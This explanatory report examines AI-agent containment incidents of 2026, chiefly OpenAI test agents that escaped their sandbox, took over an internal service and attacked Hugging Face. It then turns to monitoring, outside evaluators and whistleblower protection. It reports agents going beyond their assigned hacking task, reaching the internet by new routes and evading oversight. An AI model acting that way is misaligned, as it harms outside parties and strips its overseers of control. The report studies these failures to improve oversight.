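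OpenAI gave up time, computing power and at least one product to make these changes, so they are more than symbolic compliance. But a company under public scrutiny has strong reasons to be careful, and nobody can tell yet whether staff will still stop a run on a doubtful alert in two years, after many false alarms.

### Would better isolation have been enough?

Neither company would have had a breach if its agents had been unable to reach the internet. OpenAI's agents reached it through a shared service that supplied them with software. OpenAI removed that service from the test environment after the breach, which suggests that the company could have managed without the service, though less conveniently. System safety engineers would have removed this hazard before any test began.

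OpenAI had already tried to repair its isolation once, bringing the rebuilt service online early on 6 July with the known flaw blocked. Less than 48 hours later, the agents were back on the internet by another route. In September, after a summer of much more thorough work on isolation, a research model again got limited internet access. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

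The Anthropic cases involve a more ordinary weakness. Someone has to configure even a well-designed sandbox correctly every time, and someone else should check the configuration, so isolation depends partly on how carefully a company works.

OpenAI had other technical measures that it wasn't using. In experiments after the breach, the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT made them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI had a fair reason to leave those out, because they might have hidden how capable the models were. That reason doesn't apply to the chain-of-thought monitors, which can watch an agent without weakening it. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The most likely explanation for their absence is that OpenAI considered internal tests less risky than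 other uses, and it has said it concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous.

### Did the alerts work and the organisation fail?

The timeline strongly supports this explanation. People at OpenAI first saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the breach. They had an alert two weeks before it and proof of an administrator-level compromise six days before. The new monitors would have given them more than a day's notice, which is less than they already had. If the company did not act on two weeks' notice, another warning might not have helped unless it came with a rule about what to do next.

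However, no alert stopped the agents between 8 and 13 July, when they were planning and carrying out the attack. The June alert was also harder to interpret at the time than it seems in hindsight. It reported scanning of OpenAI's internal network during a test in which OpenAI had told agents to hack. An engineer on call could reasonably have decided that the agents were only going a little too far in their assigned task. That judgement was wrong, but OpenAI's procedures did not specify which behaviour was serious enough to stop a run.

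The timeline is therefore stronger evidence of poor organisation than of a poor safety culture. OpenAI has so far responded mostly with procedures that list the behaviours staff must report upwards and state who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If these work, the main problem was the lack of written procedures, but if staff find reasons to dismiss most alerts as false, the poor safety culture suggested by the emails about release dates will look like the better explanation.

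This case also can't show normalisation of deviance, which would require staff at OpenAI to have gradually come to accept such behaviour. Staff saw it in May, June and July, but it seems that different people saw it each time and most of their colleagues never heard about it, so the organisation could not have got used to it.

### Could an outsider have stopped it?

No outside body could have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests, and California could at most have sought a fine. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that several experts think the models may have reached a level at which OpenAI's framework required it to pause development. But OpenAI had written that rule and decided whether it applied.

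A power to stop the tests would have been little use by itself, because nobody outside OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first outsider to notice, and it went to the police without knowing whose agents had attacked it. The lawsuits came after that.

A duty to report might have helped, depending on the deadline. Suppose OpenAI had been obliged to report the alert of 27 June. With the 15 days that California allows for reportable incidents, it could have waited until 12 July, the second day of the breach. With New York's 72 hours, it would have had to report by 30 June, eleven days before the breach began. (Neither state's law in fact required such a report.)

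Even then, the regulator's report would have come from people who thought the run could safely continue, and an official who knew less about the system would probably have agreed with them. An outsider would have had a better chance on 6 July, when OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal service and was about to restart the tests. A rule requiring an outside evaluator's approval to restart after such an event would have made somebody ask what the agents had been doing with the service, and perhaps find the message board. It would also have delayed the tests by days or weeks, and companies might respond to such a rule by classifying fewer events as serious.

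### What the investigations could not establish

The published record covers only incidents that companies noticed and chose to disclose. OpenAI has not said how many alerts its responders handled in the first half of 2026. The June decision would look like a rare mistake by a good team if they investigated 500 alerts and misjudged one, but much worse if they investigated only five.

Incident counts do not show which company is safest, because a company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. According to Yang's summary of the Times story, OpenAI has had the most incidents of worrying behaviour, including some that experts consider the most serious, but Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed escapes from tests. Since four companies have had incidents, OpenAI's management is less likely to be the whole problem.

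The investigators also had far more material than they could read. METR gave much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents in the test. This omission matters because a single sentence in the instructions greatly increased cheating in Vaid's experiments. If OpenAI's instructions contained something similar, part of the remedy may be as simple as rewording them.

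METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to allow deeper investigation of the most serious ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. A log would be most informative if it also recorded which alerts staff dismissed and why, because researchers could then compare the 27 June decision with the many similar decisions that turned out well.

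## Outside evaluators and staff who raise concerns

The nonprofit METR investigated the Hugging Face breach over six days on OpenAI's premises. It sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, so the three had at most 18 working days on site between them. To read all 1,300 transcripts in that time, each person would have had to read about 72 a day, which helps explain why they left much of the reading to AI agents.

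OpenAI did not pay METR, which has a policy of refusing payment for such assessments, and METR flagged any important redactions OpenAI made. The bigger limit was the assessment's scope, which excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, OpenAI's internal investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. All of these are relevant to deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its next model.

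A month earlier, METR had said that a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. By that standard, the August visit was a first look. METR had said that narrower investigations could still be useful because they give the public basic facts sooner.

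### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic went much further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

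Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company can require redactions, but only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

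Anthropic compares this to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but bank examiners have more authority, since a bank can't send them home or ignore their agency's orders.

### OpenAI's four assessors

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, also describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's.

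METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.

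| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | Three people on site for six days, mostly studying events from 7 to 13 July | OpenAI could redact; METR flagged redactions that mattered |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; redactions only in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months, with access to selected models and records | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
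| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can redact non-public information; no results about internal-only models |

Two of these limits would have mattered a great deal in July. An internal-only model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and Transluce could not publish results about such a model. The unredacted findings would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has power over the company, but not to the public. If an employee told Apollo why the on-call staff had let the run continue in June, Apollo could not publish the explanation unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof. Apollo could still say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

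Access is still worth having on imperfect terms, because outside testers whom OpenAI let in earlier found gaps in its internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). But on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed its AI safety pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite conclusion. An inconclusive report would be worse for the public than for OpenAI.

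Both companies chose their evaluators and agreed the scope of their work. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more honest once factories no longer chose and paid them. METR and Transluce refuse payment from the companies, though they accept computing power. They still depend on the developers for access, because no one else can provide it.

### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is speeding up

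The most substantial product of such access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models now that AI does much of the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the assessment for eleven weeks. That is roughly 140 working days, nearly eight times what METR had on site for the Hugging Face investigation. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

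METR called its estimate of a doubled pace on well-specified tasks highly uncertain, and said that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not surprise it. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace did double, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

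Much of the published case that AI progress has sped up rests on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only statistical noise. When METR made other reasonable analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The published numbers are decent evidence that progress has sped up, but they don't show by how much.

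Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could only list the subjects this evidence covered, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Readers would need this information to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

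Anthropic's reason is serious. A rival that learned how Anthropic had made its training more efficient could catch up, and in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a smaller lead means more danger. But a company that only wanted to protect its profits would give the same reason. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the terms it announced in October limit redactions to preset categories. It isn't clear how much more METR could have published under the October terms.

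### What a reader can check

A reader can compare the scores of released models and see which conclusions METR says depend on hidden evidence. But outsiders cannot test the unreleased models, which matter a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

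Readers can also take METR's conduct into account. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also disclosed that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. If Anthropic had controlled the report, the public might not have learned this.

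The best evidence for inside access comes from another document METR read, the private version of a risk report Anthropic had published in August. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was technically defensible but misleading, and only someone with both versions could have noticed.

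METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low but, unlike Anthropic, concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later, possibly in part because of this criticism.

Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest. A subpoena would make up for one difference between METR and bank examiners. The public can't read bank examiners' reports either, but it doesn't need to, because the examiners' agency can act on them. With METR, the public is supposed to apply the pressure, but it can't see most of the evidence.

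### Whether METR is a check on anyone

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that if METR were bound by the rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

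The point about authority is correct, and METR would probably not dispute it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier post, states that METR had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. The point about independence is harder to settle. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so it does not need the companies' money. It has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access that summer. This is only one case, though, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions.

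A METR employee, writing for herself, has raised a different objection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An accountant can check a company's books because people agree on what the numbers mean. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about this that an auditor could check. If evaluators keep their evidence private, Cotra argues, other researchers can't test their reasoning, and the field won't develop the standards that auditing requires. Six weeks later, METR kept evidence private in its assessment of Anthropic, so other researchers couldn't test its reasoning.

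Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial answer, in which the developer states specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to confirm or disprove them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this design. One of the claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear example would disprove this claim. Finding no examples wouldn't prove it, but everyone would know what the evaluators had looked for.

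### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees have reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, left the company within hours of each other. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Most people who had left OpenAI said much less. Kelsey Piper, then at Vox, soon reported that one reason was that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth.

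Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth most of his family's net worth. After Piper's report, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, although his signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity. It dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns with the public if internal channels failed.

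The episode is a reason not to treat former employees' silence, at least before 2024, as evidence of good safety practices. Few people will complain publicly about a former employer if they risk losing most of their savings, whatever the company's safety practices are like.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

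The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both sides could be describing the same events. A researcher working with an outside evaluator has to share confidential information, and may share more than the company's rules allow because he thinks the evaluator needs it. Whether that is misconduct depends on what he shared, what the rules said, and whether OpenAI had tolerated the same thing from others. OpenAI has not published the messages or the findings of its investigation, so outsiders can't judge.

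Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who believes that colleagues lost their jobs over how they spoke to METR will be more careful with the next evaluator. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. Clear written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would help, as would a ban on disciplining anyone for honestly answering an evaluator's question. Mowshowitz reports that former safety researchers at OpenAI consider the new terms unacceptable.

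### What whistleblower protection covers

A whistleblower law typically forbids employers from punishing people for disclosing certain kinds of information to certain recipients. Each of these limits matters in AI.

California's SB 53 protects only some safety staff, and they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. It protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over the employee or over the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so a researcher who told METR about such a danger would have to find protection elsewhere. The law also does not cover METR's embedded staff, because they are not the developer's employees.

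The law requires an employee who sues to show only that her disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because an employer can usually find some rule that an employee has broken.

Many worrying decisions are also legal. An engineer may think that a company is testing a model too hastily, but if no law requires slower tests and she can't point to a specific danger, the statute doesn't cover her concern. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect more people who report AI dangers, but it has not become law.

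Protecting staff from punishment also does not make anyone listen to them. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach seem to have needed someone who could overrule the executives, rather than a lawyer. Even a well-protected whistleblower can damage her career, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and the others may not want to hire her.

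### Proposals for stronger outside checks

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes audits based on deep access to non-public information. Its four levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Labelling the levels would stop a company from presenting a six-day visit as equivalent to permanent inspection. None of the 2026 arrangements comes close to the highest level, since they all depend on the company's cooperation. Cotra's objection also applies, because even an auditor who sees everything needs a way to tell whether a system is safe.

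Somebody would also have to check the auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a board in 2002 that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. An audit standards board for AI could do the same. The AI Evaluator Forum has made a modest start with a voluntary standard, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. However, listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, so such a board reduces the conflict of interest without removing it. An AI board would also need experts who could otherwise be doing the audits.

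Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that an American standards body test frontier models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body. FINRA is a private organisation that stockbrokers pay for, but nearly all American brokers that deal with the public have to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees it. Without those features, an AI version would look more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years.

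FINRA also has thousands of members, so unlike a body funded by a handful of AI companies, it can offend any one of them without putting its funding at risk. Despite this and its legal powers, its record is mixed. It and its predecessor repeatedly inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. This would meet part of Gyges's objection, because a company could no longer end the arrangement whenever it liked. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers still "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants standards for measurement, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix what evaluators find, and clear responsibility for doing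 so. The duty to fix problems is the most important of these. It is also the one companies are least likely to accept voluntarily, because it gives an outsider some control over the release date.

METR's proposal for incident investigations is more modest. Independent researchers would lead or review an inquiry into each serious incident and try to trace the behaviour to the training that produced it. They might retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) documented 44 incidents, though the companies involved approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

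Air accident investigators can demand evidence, and their recommendations are influential, though not binding. An equivalent body for AI would need the same legal power, because in August 2026 the most important questions were outside the scope METR and OpenAI had agreed on. It would learn only from failures that somebody noticed and survived. But its reports would be about specific events, so it could start work before anyone had settled how to measure a model's safety.
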